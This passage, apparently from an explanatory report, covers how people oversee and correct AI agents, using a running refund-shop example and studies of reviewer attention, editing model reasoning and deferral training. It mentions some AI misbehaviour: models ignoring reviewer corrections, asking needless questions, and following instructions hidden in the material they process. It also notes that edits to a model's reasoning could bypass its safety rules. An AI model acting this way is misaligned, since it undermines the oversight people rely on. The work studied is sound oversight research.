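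| An assistant's everyday actions | Seven actions out of 18 | 60% |

People did worst at catching errors where errors were rarest, perhaps because a run of good results makes them less careful. But the studies also differed in their participants, tasks and kinds of error, so rarity may not be the reason. Testing this would require an experiment that varies only how often the system is wrong. Until someone runs one, designers should be wary of applying a catch rate from a study full of errors to a system that is nearly always right.

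### Ways to keep reviewers attentive

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) extends Bainbridge's argument to AI agents. An agent produces plans, actions and explanations faster than a person can read them, and that person usually has their own work to do, so they begin to approve by habit. Over time, they also get less practice at the task and become less able to judge it. The paper sums this up as "oversight degrades the overseer". It adds that developers who treat careless approvals as a sign of success may train agents to write plans that are easy to skim.

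This is a position paper with no experiment of its own, and some of its claims have better support than others. The studies above support the claim that people approve too easily. The claim that using agents weakens people's skills rests on research into older kinds of automation, early studies of people using AI, and personal accounts, including an anonymous Reddit post.

Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the person has to authorize as it works. They partly accept a second objection, that better displays and records will solve the problem, but doubt that more information will help people who are too tired to read it. Their remedies therefore cover how companies organize the work as well as what appears on the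 screen. The table shows how some of these remedies would apply to the refund shop, with a likely drawback of each.

| Remedy | In the shop | Likely drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Decide first | Staff enter an amount before they see the assistant's | Staff repeat much of the work |
| Ask for reasons | Before a large refund, staff answer "What does this approval assume?" | Staff may start to give stock answers |
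| Review in batches | Staff look through ten related refunds together | Customers wait longer |
| Plant errors | The software inserts false refunds to see whether staff stop them | Staff may resent the tests |
| Rotate the work | Staff spend part of each day preparing refunds by hand | The shop gets less benefit from the assistant |
| Separate the roles | The reviewer has no target for the number of refunds paid | The shop needs more people |

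Some of these measures deliberately add effort to make a person think before approving. Researchers often call such measures cognitive forcing functions. Buçinca and colleagues tested three in the meal experiment. Some participants chose an ingredient before seeing the AI's suggestion, some had to wait 30 seconds for it, and some saw it only if they clicked a button. Overall, these participants followed wrong suggestions significantly less often than those who saw a suggestion and explanation immediately, but they still followed some.

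The participants disliked the extra effort and gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most. On average, the measures helped people who like demanding mental work more than others. They also take time. A 30-second wait before each of 40 refunds would add 20 minutes a day, and the same wait would make an agent that asks for hundreds of approvals in a session almost unusable.

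*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) is a closer test of asking for reasons. In the experiment, 214 people did writing tasks with an AI system, which showed them a plan of its steps and a draft. Before judging the draft, one group answered short questions about the assumptions behind the plan, another considered what would happen if a key step changed, a third did both, and a fourth did neither.

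The questions about assumptions reduced overreliance the most and did not increase mental effort. Doing both exercises seemed to add no benefit and may have been worse than doing one. But participants thought imagining a changed step was more helpful, so a designer relying on their feedback might have picked the less effective version.

Friction does not always work. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people making decisions about violence risk in psychiatry, in which three measures that added friction failed to reduce the bias caused by AI recommendations. The measures were least effective for people who do not enjoy effortful thinking.

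All these experiments also leave out the repetition that makes approval difficult. Someone who thinks about a question the first time may fill in the answer without thinking by the fiftieth, like the numbers in Bainbridge's logs. This is a reason to keep friction for a small number of costly or irreversible actions, where it can be worth the extra time. Under the earlier cost rule, if a question adds $1 to each refund review but raises the catch rate from 14% to 50%, each review would cost $4.38 and prevent an average loss of $5.

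### Finding out whether reviewers are paying attention

A company cannot tell how attentive its reviewers are from their approval rate, and real errors may be too rare to show what share the reviewers catch. If one refund in 200 is wrong, an employee would have to review about 4,000 refunds to encounter 20 errors, which would take 100 working days. If the software planted two false refunds in every 100, the employee would encounter 20 in 1,000 reviews. That sample is still small, so an employee who normally catches 80% of errors could easily catch anywhere from 13 to 19 of the 20.

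Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a reviewer who misses a test could be given a break, a different task or more training. Feedback may also help directly. After Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants the results of their first three tasks, participants fixed 51% of silent errors, up from 28%. But every participant received this feedback, so practice may explain some or all of the improvement.

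Planted errors have their own risks. Bainbridge warned against making a computer fail more often to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. The shop could reduce this problem by telling staff that some refunds are tests and revealing each one afterwards, so nobody blames the assistant for them. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that measuring reviewers is also a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may learn to satisfy the measure instead of doing the job better. An employee might get better at spotting planted refunds but not real mistakes.

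Bainbridge's suggestions included letting operators control the process by hand for a short time in each shift, or practise on a simulator. She concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the most investment in training, because their operators rarely have to step in. A shop whose assistant makes one mistake in 200 therefore has good reason to keep its staff calculating some refunds themselves.

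### What European law asks of overseers

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. According to Mitchell and colleagues' summary, overseers must be able to watch for anomalies, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the system's output, intervene, and disregard, override or reverse the output. High-risk uses include hiring and credit scoring, but an ordinary refund assistant would probably not count. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that the EU had postponed the rules for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

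Mitchell and colleagues complain that such rules barely address whether a person can realistically do all this at every decision point. Article 14 lists automation bias as a danger but sets no minimum share of errors that people must catch. A provider could supply clear information, a warning about automation bias and a working stop button, and users might still approve most of the system's errors.

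## How an override changes the rest of the reasoning

If a reviewer catches the $70 error and only changes the payment to $30, the $70 stays in the record, where other steps may already depend on it. When a person overrides an earlier step, the software therefore discards the later steps that depended on it and rebuilds the state from what is left, and the system continues from there.

### Finding the steps that depend on a mistake

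Suppose the shop also requires customers to return goods before it refunds more than $50. The assistant has taken five steps and proposes a sixth.

| Step | What the record contains | After the person corrects step 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Look up order | Two lamps at $30 each, delivery $10 | Keep |
| 2. Check policy | Refund the damaged item; refund delivery only if the whole order was damaged | Keep |
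| 3. Calculate amount | $70 | Change to $30 |
| 4. Check policy | The refund is over $50, so the customer must return the goods | Discard |
| 5. Look up order | The customer paid by card | Keep |
| 6. Ask customer (proposed) | "Please send back both lamps" | Discard |

If the person corrects step 3 but leaves step 4 in place, the assistant may ask the customer to send back two lamps, one of which works, for a $30 refund. The amount is now right, so a reviewer who checks only the amount will approve the case.

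In the earlier notation, the state before the override is (Q, R₁, R₂, R₃, R₄, R₅). It should become (Q, R₁, R₂, R₃′, R₅), where R₃′ is the corrected calculation. The simplest method is to cut everything after the correction, which leaves (Q, R₁, R₂, R₃′). This removes every step that depended on R₃, but it also removes step 5, so the assistant has to look up the payment method again. The loss is worse when the discarded steps include a person's own work. In the data-analysis study by Kazemitabaar and colleagues, some participants avoided correcting early steps for this reason.

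Software should not delete the record of an action that has already affected the outside world. If the assistant had sent the message in step 6 and that entry were then deleted, the customer would still have the wrong instructions, but the assistant would have no record of sending them. The entry should stay in the state, marked as a mistake, so that the assistant can send a correction.

How much reasoning to discard after an override depends on the task. Each step of a mathematical solution usually builds on the one before it, whereas many deductions in a logic puzzle don't depend on each other. *In-Place Feedback* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2025) used the language model GPT-5-mini to correct other models' reasoning and remove whatever depended on the error. Another language model then judged the edits.

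| Judgment of the edit | Mathematics | Logic puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriate | 40.6% | 53.9% |
| Removed too much | 18.2% | 0.7% |
| Left dependent steps in place | 3.8% | 39.9% |
| Made only part of the correction | 33.4% | – |
| Misapplied the correction or rewrote too much | 4.0% | 5.5% |

Software that guesses from the text which steps depend on which will often be wrong, especially when the reasoning isn't linear. A system of discrete actions could avoid some of the guessing by logging which earlier results each action used. If the log shows that step 4 used the $70, the software can discard step 4 as soon as that amount changes.

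### Five ways to intervene

A person who sees the wrong calculation can respond in several ways, and each leaves the system with a different state.

| Operation | In the refund example | What the system continues from | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comment and ask for another try | Write "only one lamp was broken" | The old record, including the $70, plus the comment | The model may ignore or misread the comment |
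| Edit a step in place | Change $70 to $30 | The corrected record | The person has to know the right content |
| Prune a branch | Delete the calculation and everything based on it | The record as it stood before the calculation | The model may make the same mistake again |
| Add a premise | Insert "one lamp arrived undamaged" before the calculation | The earlier record plus the new fact | The model may not apply the fact correctly |
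| Choose another action | Replace "issue refund" with "calculate amount" | The old record plus the new action | The $70 is still there to copy |

Pruning alone returns the model to the exact state in which it went wrong. Since the policy π(a | s) depends only on the state, each next step has the same probability as before. A model that always picks the most probable step will repeat its mistake, while one that chooses with some randomness might not. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Interaction*, argue that even an edited record can resemble the original closely enough for the model to reproduce the same errors. Pruning works best when the unwanted step comes at the end, or when the person adds something in its place.

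### Tests with real users

*Vis-CoT* (Pather, Krasniqi and colleagues, 2025) tested several of these operations with 24 people at a university. Its system displays a chain of thought as a graph, with each step as a node. A user can flag a step as wrong, prune a step along with everything that follows from it, or "graft" a new step onto an earlier one. After a graft, the software joins the unflagged steps leading to that point, adds the user's step, and asks the model to continue from there. A flagged step stays visible to the user, but the model no longer receives it.

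In one case, the model had to count the legs on a farm after the farmer sold some cows and bought some chickens. It correctly reached 98, then added two for the farmer and answered 100. The user pruned the step about the farmer, which also removed the final sum that depended on it, and accepted 98. The correction took less than 15 seconds and required no further reasoning from the model.

The comparison group saw the same kind of reasoning from the same model, Llama-2-70B-Chat, but could only accept an answer or have the model start again.

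| Task | Answer only, no reasoning | Accept or start again | Vis-CoT |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 51.4% | 74.8% | 91.7% |
| Yes-or-no questions needing several facts (StrategyQA) | 63.2% | 79.5% | 94.1% |
| Planning trips and events | 45.0% | 68.0% | 92.0% |

Vis-CoT users made an average of 2.1 interventions per task and finished in 285 seconds, compared with 411 seconds for people who could only start again. But Vis-CoT took longer when the model's first answer was right.

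These gains are large, but they don't show that editing is better than commenting, because the comparison group could not comment. It is also unclear how much the model contributed. Most university students can do school mathematics, and a user who grafts the correct calculation onto the graph has done part of the problem themselves. A group working without AI would have shown whether people did better with the model than alone. Pather and colleagues also do not report how many problems each person attempted or how uncertain the percentages are. Llama-2 dates from 2023, and newer models make far fewer errors of this kind for users to correct.

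Choi and colleagues asked fifteen people who had each written at least one academic paper in English to correct a model's summaries of papers they knew well. Participants tried commenting, editing in place, and a mixed version that let them choose between the two. On average, they rated editing above commenting on all five questions, with the largest difference on fatigue. When they commented, the model rewrote the entire summary, so they had to read everything again, and it sometimes undid changes they had already accepted.

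Participants rated the mixed version highest. They described using comments to reorganize a summary and then editing the details by hand. Commenting was useful when they knew what they wanted but not how to word it. Like the study of Hippo, this one measured people's impressions. It did not count the errors left in the summaries, so it cannot show that the preferred method produced more accurate ones.

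### Tests with simulated corrections

The larger experiments replaced the person with software that had the correct answer. In the main tests by Choi and colleagues, GPT-5-mini compared a model's solution with the correct answer, identified the earliest serious error and suggested a fix without revealing the final answer. For the logic puzzles, a solver program identified up to four wrong entries and gave the correct ones.

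The model received the same corrections in three ways. With the first method, the correction came as a comment after the old answer, and the model wrote a new answer from the beginning. With in-place feedback, GPT-5-mini changed the faulty text and removed what depended on it, and the model continued from the edited version. The third method sent the edited version as a new message but kept the old conversation, which helps separate the effect of the edit from the effect of removing the old text. The table shows the share of problems solved by the last round of correction.

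| Model and test | Before correction | Comment | Edit, old conversation kept | Edit, old conversation removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, hard MATH problems | 55.0% | 86.2% | 85.8% | 92.8% |
| Gemma-3-4B, hard MATH problems | 49.2% | 82.8% | 84.6% | 87.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GPQA | 10.3% | 46.0% | 61.1% | 69.1% |
| Gemma-3-4B, GPQA | 5.6% | 27.0% | 51.6% | 53.2% |

On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, most of an override's advantage over commenting came from showing the model a corrected version of its work. On the mathematics problems, Qwen benefited only when the old conversation was removed. Results on the logic puzzles suggest why the old text matters. As a conversation grew longer, models kept most of their correct entries but accepted fewer corrections, and they became less likely to fix related errors that the corrections did not mention.

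Edits usually had a smaller advantage over comments in larger models. Gemma-3-27B solved 92.4% of the mathematics problems with edits and 91.0% with comments. On the logic puzzles, Llama-3.1-70B did slightly worse with edits (47.5%) than with comments (49.2%) when the solver named only two errors at a time. Choi and colleagues attribute this partly to wrong reasoning that remained around the edited text, as in step 4 of the refund example.

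Knowing the right fix mattered even more than whether it was delivered as an edit or a comment. When the simulated reviewer identified the error but did not suggest a correction, Qwen solved only 23.0% of the GPQA questions with edits and 15.9% with comments. Reviewers who can tell that a step looks wrong but don't know how to correct it can therefore expect much less improvement on hard problems.

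Deep Interaction also lets a user edit the reasoning directly, but then starts the model again with a new prompt. Software compares the original and edited versions and divides the reasoning into three parts:

- **Before the edit:** it removes filler phrases and hides the numbers, so that the model does not simply copy its old working.
- **The edit:** it puts the changed text in bold.
- **After the edit:** it deletes the text and keeps only section headings, if there are any.

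A second language model condenses the result into a short guide, which the main model receives with the original question. Hiding numbers would be risky for a refund unless the question contained the prices, because the assistant would need them to recalculate the amount.

Zhou and colleagues tested Deep Interaction on 20,000 difficult questions in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology. The model answered 54.2% correctly without help. One round of correction raised that to 65.2% with comments and 74.9% with Deep Interaction, and up to four rounds raised it to 80.4% and 86.7%. On university entrance questions with images, the model scored 80.8% with comments and 87.0% with Deep Interaction after one round. Deep Interaction had only a small lead over a stronger rival method based on step-by-step interaction, scoring 96.8% against 96.1% after five rounds.

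QAgent, a language model with access to the worked solutions, supplied the corrections in these large tests. The researchers also compared it with students from highly ranked universities on 200 problems that the model being corrected had first answered wrongly. Within four rounds, the students' corrections led to 172 right answers and QAgent's to 150. This suggests that the simulation did not exaggerate what capable people could achieve on those problems. However, QAgent's total rose by exactly 50 in each of the last three rounds, so the researchers may have selected the problems by how many rounds QAgent needed. If so, the comparison is weaker evidence of how closely QAgent resembles a person.

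In a separate test, removing the processing of the edited text lowered the correction rate, the share of corrections after which the model gets the targeted step right, by about 23%. Replacing editable answers with three rounds of conversation history lowered it by about 11%. How the software processes an edit may therefore matter as much as letting people make one. The test removed all the processing at once, so it cannot show how much discarding later steps contributed.

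In both sets of simulations, the corrector already had the answer or a worked solution, so the simulations measure how efficiently someone with that knowledge can steer a model to a correct answer. A staff member who misreads the policy could steer the refund assistant to a wrong amount just as efficiently.

### Inserting guidance automatically

Editing works because a language model continues from whatever text is in its reasoning, including text that someone else put there. *Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* (2025) turns this into a general method. A function intervene(x, r) takes the question x and the reasoning so far r, and returns either "no intervention" or a new version of the reasoning. The model then continues from the new version instead of r.

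In the simplest form, software checks the end of the text for a trigger as the model generates it. The trigger could be the marker that opens or closes the reasoning, or a word such as "wait". When it appears, the software adds a sentence in the model's voice. For a request to avoid commas, it adds "I should ensure the answer does not use any commas." Adding the sentence at the start of the reasoning worked best.

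This intervention was automated, and no person inspected the reasoning or decided that it needed correction. In the tests on following instructions, another language model wrote a reminder, and software turned it into a first-person sentence. On 500 prompts with checkable instructions, R1-Qwen-32B was 6.7 percentage points more accurate with the inserted sentence than with the original prompt, and 1.9 points more accurate than with the reminder in the prompt.

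In a second test, the model was supposed to ignore an unrelated instruction hidden in the material it had to work on. R1-Qwen-32B ignored it in 34.8% of cases with the original prompt, 46.2% with a reminder in the prompt, 50.2% with a sentence in its reasoning, and 66.4% with both. Its performance on the main task hardly changed.

The refund shop could use the same method to add "I should check whether the whole order was damaged" before every calculation. This would work more like an edited rule than an override. It might prevent the $70 mistake, but it would not address a mistake the shop had not foreseen.

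Both inserting guidance and editing in place require software that can make a model continue from altered text. According to Choi and colleagues, most commercial providers do not offer this, so a company that uses a provider's model might have to send its corrections in a new prompt, as Deep Interaction does. Choi and colleagues also warn that someone could use edits to get around a model's safety rules, and suggest running each edit through a safety filter before the model continues.

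### How models respond to altered steps

An edit can influence a model without controlling what it does next. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) automatically altered correct reasoning and checked whether models still reached the right answer. They tested nine openly available reasoning models on 1,157 problems in mathematics, science and logic that every model had solved. They made each alteration at five points, from 10% to 90% of the way through the reasoning, and had the model continue eight times from each point.

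The table shows how each of the seven alterations changed the length of the reasoning. It gives the median across the nine models because one of them, Phi-4-reasoning-plus, wrote more than four times as much after every alteration.

| Kind | Alteration | Median change in length |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | Add a correct step written by another model | +6% |
| Harmless | Reword all the reasoning so far | −37% |
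| Noise | Insert random characters into a step | +18% |
| Noise | Replace a step with a paragraph from Wikipedia | +158% |
| Misleading | Add a wrong step | +16% |
| Misleading | Add a false mathematical fact | +20% |
| Misleading | Replace a step with the start of unrelated reasoning | +35% |

Most models usually recovered from all seven. On the logic problems, eight of the nine models answered at least 94% correctly after one wrong step. The smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, answered 63% correctly, although a model that weak might have failed some problems on a second try even if nothing had been changed. After five wrong steps, with some of the model's own reasoning between them, the smallest model fell to 46% and the others scored between 85% and 99%.

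After an alteration, models were more likely to express doubt, writing something like "Wait, no" and returning to the problem, and they often recovered this way. But rewording the earlier reasoning removed many expressions of doubt, and the models then questioned themselves less, wrote less and made more errors than after the other alterations. A reviewer therefore has reason to change only the faulty step instead of rewording the whole chain.

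Deep Interaction improved accuracy even though it rewrites the whole chain and its filter removes phrases such as "check". This is compatible with von Recum and colleagues' result because they started with reasoning that was already right, while Zhou and colleagues started with wrong reasoning and added a correction. The rewriting could still do harm that the benefit of the correction hides.

### Whether a right correction lasts

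A model that can recognize and reject a wrong step someone has inserted might also reject a correct one. For example, if a reviewer corrects the calculation to $30, the assistant could continue with "Wait, the customer paid $70" and return to its original mistake.

von Recum and colleagues provide some indirect evidence. When they added a correct step from another model, one model replied "Wait, actually, that's correct" and gave a reason before continuing. Models generally still reached the right answer after such steps. But these steps agreed with reasoning that was already correct. A reviewer's correction contradicts what the model has just concluded, and the model may find it harder to accept.

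The logic puzzles are closer to the refund case. Choi and colleagues report that, even with in-place feedback, models often overwrote corrections when they later returned to the same entries. The correction rates for Deep Interaction also show that models do not reliably act on good advice. Across the four subjects, 63% to 72% of QAgent's corrections produced the right result at the targeted step, compared with 45% to 55% for comments. Not all the failures were drift, since a model can accept a correction and then make a new mistake carrying it out.

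A model that accepts every edit will also accept wrong ones. Zhou and colleagues warn that their method may lead a model to follow a wrong correction and then make up a justification for it, though they did not measure how often this happens.

The reviewer's accuracy determines whether keeping wrong edits or undoing right ones causes more errors. Suppose staff edit 100 calculations, and every wrong edit replaces an amount that was right. One assistant keeps all the edits, while another restores its original amount after half of the wrong edits and a tenth of the right ones.

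| Right edits out of 100 | Right results if the assistant keeps every edit | Right results if it rejects some |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 90 | 86 |
| 70 | 70 | 78 |

With these rates, the assistant that questions edits does better only if fewer than about 83% of the edits are right. The same tradeoff could affect attempts to improve models' recovery. von Recum and colleagues found that adding "Wait" after an alteration generally improved recovery, especially from unrelated reasoning, but after a reviewer's correction it might lead the model to question an amount that is now right.

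The shop's staff can preserve a correction without relying on the model's reasoning by overriding the payment itself. If they correct the calculation instead, the software can store the corrected $30 separately and compare it with the next payment the assistant proposes. If the amounts differ, the software would ask for approval again, showing both figures and what the assistant wrote after the correction. The reviewer could then see whether the assistant had repeated its old mistake or found a mistake in the correction.

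## Training a system to ask for help and to learn from overrides

Overriding the $70 payment corrects one case, but the assistant may repeat the mistake because its policy has not changed. The shop can use its overrides to train the assistant to recognize the cases it should hand to a person, or to handle those cases correctly itself. HILA, mentioned earlier for its three actions, is an attempt to do both.

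### Learning when to defer

Most of the methods described earlier decide when to ask by comparing a score with a fixed threshold. Yang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Collaboration with Humans*, instead made deferral an action that the policy learns to choose. In HILA, three copies of a language model work on the same problem for three rounds. In each round, every copy picks one action:

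- **Evaluate:** endorse an answer that one of the copies has already given.
- **Create:** write a new solution from scratch.
- **Defer:** ask an expert and adopt the expert's solution.

The state contains the question, the discussion so far, the copy's own latest solution and the other copies' solutions. Software can add simple cues, such as whether the copies agree and whether more work seems likely to help.

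The reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus a penalty that depends on the action. Evaluating has no penalty, creating has a small one and deferring has the largest. Yang, Cao and colleagues tried penalties of 0.05 to 0.2 for creating and 0.1 to 0.5 for deferring.

For each state in the training data, they tried every available action and compared the rewards. An action's advantage is its reward minus the average reward of all the actions tried from that state:

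A(s, a) = R(s, a) − average reward in state s

Training makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. Suppose another copy of the refund assistant has proposed $70, a fresh calculation also gives $70, and the expert says $30. With penalties of 0.1 for creating and 0.3 for deferring, the average reward is (0 − 0.1 + 0.7)/3 = 0.2.

| Action | Answer | Reward | Advantage | Probability before | Probability after |
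|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluate | $70 | 0 | −0.2 | 50% | 48% |
| Create | $70 | −0.1 | −0.3 | 30% | 29% |
| Defer | $30 | 0.7 | +0.5 | 20% | 23% |

The starting probabilities are invented, and the last column shows one simple update applied directly to them. HILA changes the model's parameters instead, with extra terms that keep the policy close to its starting point and stop it from settling on one action too early.

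If all three actions had produced the right answer, the rewards would have been 1, 0.9 and 0.7, and the advantages about +0.13, +0.03 and −0.17. The assistant would learn not to ask the expert. But the advantages are the same if all three answers are wrong, because subtracting the average reward leaves only the differences in the actions' penalties. When even the expert fails, training favours endorsing a wrong answer because endorsing has the smallest penalty. A shop would probably prefer the assistant to stop without paying, but HILA has no such action.

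The reward is also the same for every wrong answer, so a shop would need to make it depend on the size of the loss, as the earlier cost rule does.

Better decisions about when to ask do not teach the model to solve the problems it hands over. HILA therefore has a second training loop. Whenever a copy defers, the system saves the problem with the expert's reasoning and answer, then trains the model to reproduce that solution token by token. The combined loss, which training tries to reduce, is

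total loss = loss for choosing actions + λ × loss for reproducing the expert's solution

where λ sets the weight of the second part, which applies only when the action was "defer". The training data contained about 8,000 groups of compared actions and 2,000 expert solutions.

### HILA's results and its substitute expert

Language models served as the expert in these experiments, GPT-4o-mini for Llama models and the stronger GPT-4o for Qwen models. The results therefore leave out the delays, fatigue and misunderstandings that come with asking a person.

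The table gives the scores for Llama-3.1-8B. The middle column shows the best of nine other methods, most of which have several copies of the model debate or divide up the work.

| Test | Model alone | Best other method | HILA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 72.8% | 84.9% | 89.9% |
| AMC (competition mathematics) | 8.0% | 20.5% | 35.8% |
| AIME (harder competition mathematics) | 3.0% | 5.8% | 9.4% |
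| HumanEval (short programs) | 47.6% | 62.2% | 72.2% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 58.0% | 69.9% | 73.6% |

The comparison favours HILA because the other methods could not consult GPT-4o-mini. Comparing HILA at different stages is a better way to judge the training.

| Stage | GSM8K: correct / deferred | AMC: correct / deferred | MMLU: correct / deferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 88.2% / 29% | 33.3% / 24% | 68.3% / 19% |
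| After learning when to defer | 88.4% / 26% | 32.5% / 20% | 70.5% / 15% |
| After also learning from the expert's solutions | 89.9% / 17% | 35.8% / 12% | 73.6% / 5% |

Even before training, HILA beat every other method on GSM8K and AMC, so most of its lead there came from the design and the access to a stronger model. Training made the system ask for much less help and slightly raised its accuracy. The second loop accounts for most of both changes.

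HILA's results depended heavily on the quality of the expert. With the weaker GPT-3.5-turbo as the expert, untrained HILA solved only 17.5% of the AMC problems, fewer than the best method without an expert.

Yang, Cao and colleagues also tested the trained model without the expert's help. Its score rose from 72.8% to 82.1% on GSM8K, but only from 8.0% to 10.8% on AMC. The model had retained some of what it learned from the expert, but it still relied heavily on help with hard problems. It may have gained most on GSM8K because its training data included that test's own practice problems.

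### Why corrections on the system's own path matter

HILA's second loop is a form of imitation learning, in which a system learns by copying an expert. The simplest version, behavioural cloning, trains the system on records of the expert's work. The shop could collect 1,000 refunds calculated by experienced staff and train the assistant to copy them. But if the staff never made the mistake of charging a customer's broken lamp to the wrong total, none of the records would show what to do once that mistake has put $70 in the state.

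*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) explains how quickly this gap can grow. Suppose a system makes a mistake with probability ε in the situations the expert encountered. Over T steps, the chance of a first mistake is at most Tε. That mistake may lead to an unfamiliar situation, where in the worst case the system gets all the remaining steps wrong, up to T. The expected number of mistakes can therefore reach about T²ε. With 20 steps and a 1% error rate, that is four mistakes, compared with 0.2 if one mistake never led to another.

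Their remedy, DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), collects the expert's advice in the situations the learner gets itself into:

1. Train a policy on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Let that policy act, and record the states it reaches.
3. Ask the expert what they would have done in each of those states.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data, train a new policy and repeat.

Under certain assumptions, the expected extra cost then grows in proportion to T instead of T². One assumption is that the expert could recover quickly from the learner's mistake. If one wrong action spoils every later step, as deleting a database with no backup might, the advantage can disappear. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, adds that the guarantee depends on whether the learner can imitate the expert well in the states it visits.

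DAgger is awkward for people because they must say what they would do while the system is in control. A driver who turns the wheel and gets no response from the car may start to steer unnaturally. *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) therefore lets the expert decide when to take over. The expert watches the system drive, takes control when the car enters a dangerous situation and steers it back to safety. Only the expert's actions during the takeover become training data.

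They tested the method on a car weaving between stationary cars on a two-lane road. Every system started from the same 10,000 expert actions and then learned from up to 10,000 more over five rounds. In simulation, the system trained on takeovers learned faster and more steadily than those trained with DAgger or further demonstrations, as measured by collisions and departures from the road. In the last round it needed fewer corrections than planned because it rarely got into unsafe situations.

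Takeovers can also help determine when a system should ask for help. Kelly and colleagues ran several neural networks side by side and measured doubt by how much they disagreed. They recorded the doubt at each takeover and set the threshold at the average of the last quarter of those values, when the policy was closest to its final form. The refund shop could similarly record the assistant's confidence at each override and use those records to choose a threshold for deferral.

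### When the model writes its own corrections

A language model can sometimes supply the correction itself if given a worked solution. In *InT*, Yang, Bai and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-4B-Instruct its own failed attempt at a mathematics problem and a reference solution, usually written by a person. The model compared the two, identified its first mistake and wrote one replacement step. It then continued from that step without access to the reference solution.

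The researchers tried this on 334 problems that the model had failed to solve in 128 attempts each. The table shows the results when the model continued 32 times from each starting point.

| Continue from | Correct attempts | Problems solved at least once |
|---|---|---|
| The original mistake | 0.07% | 29 |
| The step before the mistake | 0.07% | 31 |
| A correction written without the reference solution | 0.17% | 47 |
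| A correction written with the reference solution | 1.56% | 80 |

Removing the mistake hardly helped, as with pruning in the previous section. Replacing it with a good step helped much more, although nearly all attempts still failed.

For training, Yang, Bai and colleagues kept only corrections that had led to at least one right answer. They trained the model on its own steps up to the mistake, followed by the correction, and left out the rest of the solution. The model trained this way solved 202 of 235 test problems at least once. Including the rest of the solution in training reduced that to 111, perhaps because it taught the model to follow one continuation instead of exploring others.

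The model then went through ordinary reinforcement learning. On 40 problems from IMO-AnswerBench, a set at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad, its accuracy rose from 11.7% to 25.6%. Reinforcement learning without the corrections raised it to 23.5%, so the corrections added only about two of the 14 percentage points. Across all four tests, accuracy averaged 34.9% with the corrections and 32.0% without them.

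Training first on complete reference solutions was harmful. After the same reinforcement learning, that model averaged 21.2%, below the original model's 25.1%. This fits the argument behind DAgger, since the corrections, unlike the reference solutions, started from the model's own reasoning. However, the reference solutions also differed in style from the model's normal writing, and Yang, Bai and colleagues think this disrupted its existing skills.

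A staff override has the same form as these corrections, with the assistant's own steps followed by a person's replacement. The shop could train on that part of the record after checking that the corrected refund was right.

### Finding where a model decides to ask

An intervention also marks the moment something went wrong inside the model. *Human Interventions as Labels* (Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe, 2026) used these moments to find out why language models ask unnecessary questions.

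In the experiment, a model received a request such as "Ship the Sam draft now" with a list of three items, and had to act on one item or ask a question. Each request appeared twice with identical wording, once with a list that made it clear and once with a list that made it ambiguous. The experiment required models that sometimes asked and sometimes acted when the request was clear, and five of 13 model families qualified. Four of the five asked a needless question in 84–90% of clear cases, and the fifth, Phi-4, did so in 36%.

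A fixed rule generated the "human interventions". It had access to the item each request referred to, marked every needless question as an intervention and supplied the right action. Two people checked samples of its verdicts. One was an independent annotator who could not see the right answers. On 60 cases, their agreement with the rule was 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The other was the paper's first author, whose agreement was 0.93, but the case names accidentally shown on screen gave away the answer. One of the agreement scores was 0.79 before the independent annotator corrected three typing errors. These checks support the rule's verdicts, but they don't show what a real supervisor would have noticed while doing other work.

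Each layer of a language model produces a long list of numbers as it processes text. Zavattari and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the numbers produced just before the model replied. One probe, trained with the rule's interventions as labels, predicted whether the model would ask. Another predicted whether the request was ambiguous.

A probe can find a pattern that has no effect on the decision, so the researchers also changed the models' activations along the direction the first probe had found. At the best layer, a large change turned 72–100% of the needless questions into actions, depending on the model. Changes in random directions had almost no effect, but they were smaller. At a comparable setting, the probe's direction changed 12–20% of the decisions in four models and 75% in Phi-4, while random directions at the same layers changed none.

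In the four models that asked most often, the second probe usually classified the request as clear even when the model went on to ask about it. Altering this internal signal in two models had almost no effect on whether they asked. Training these models to detect ambiguity better would probably not help, because the information was already there and the decision to ask did not depend on it. In Phi-4, by contrast, the internal signal that the request was clear was much weaker when the model asked needlessly.

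Both probes then ran alongside Qwen2.5-3B. If the request looked clear and the model was about to ask a question, software changed the model's internal numbers once, just before the reply. Over three runs of 200 cases, this reduced total failures from 272 to 57, though the model also asked slightly fewer useful questions. Simply instructing the model not to ask unnecessary questions led to more interventions in every run.

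Training on the corrections gave less predictable results. Ordinary training across all layers met every target in nine of the ten runs on four models, but it failed in all three runs on Qwen because the model also asked 11 to 14 fewer useful questions out of about 100. Training only the layers around the decision worked in every run on Qwen, but it made gemma-2-2b stop asking questions, even when the request was ambiguous. The researchers wrote down two rules for predicting which method would work on a new model, and both failed.

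### What override records leave out

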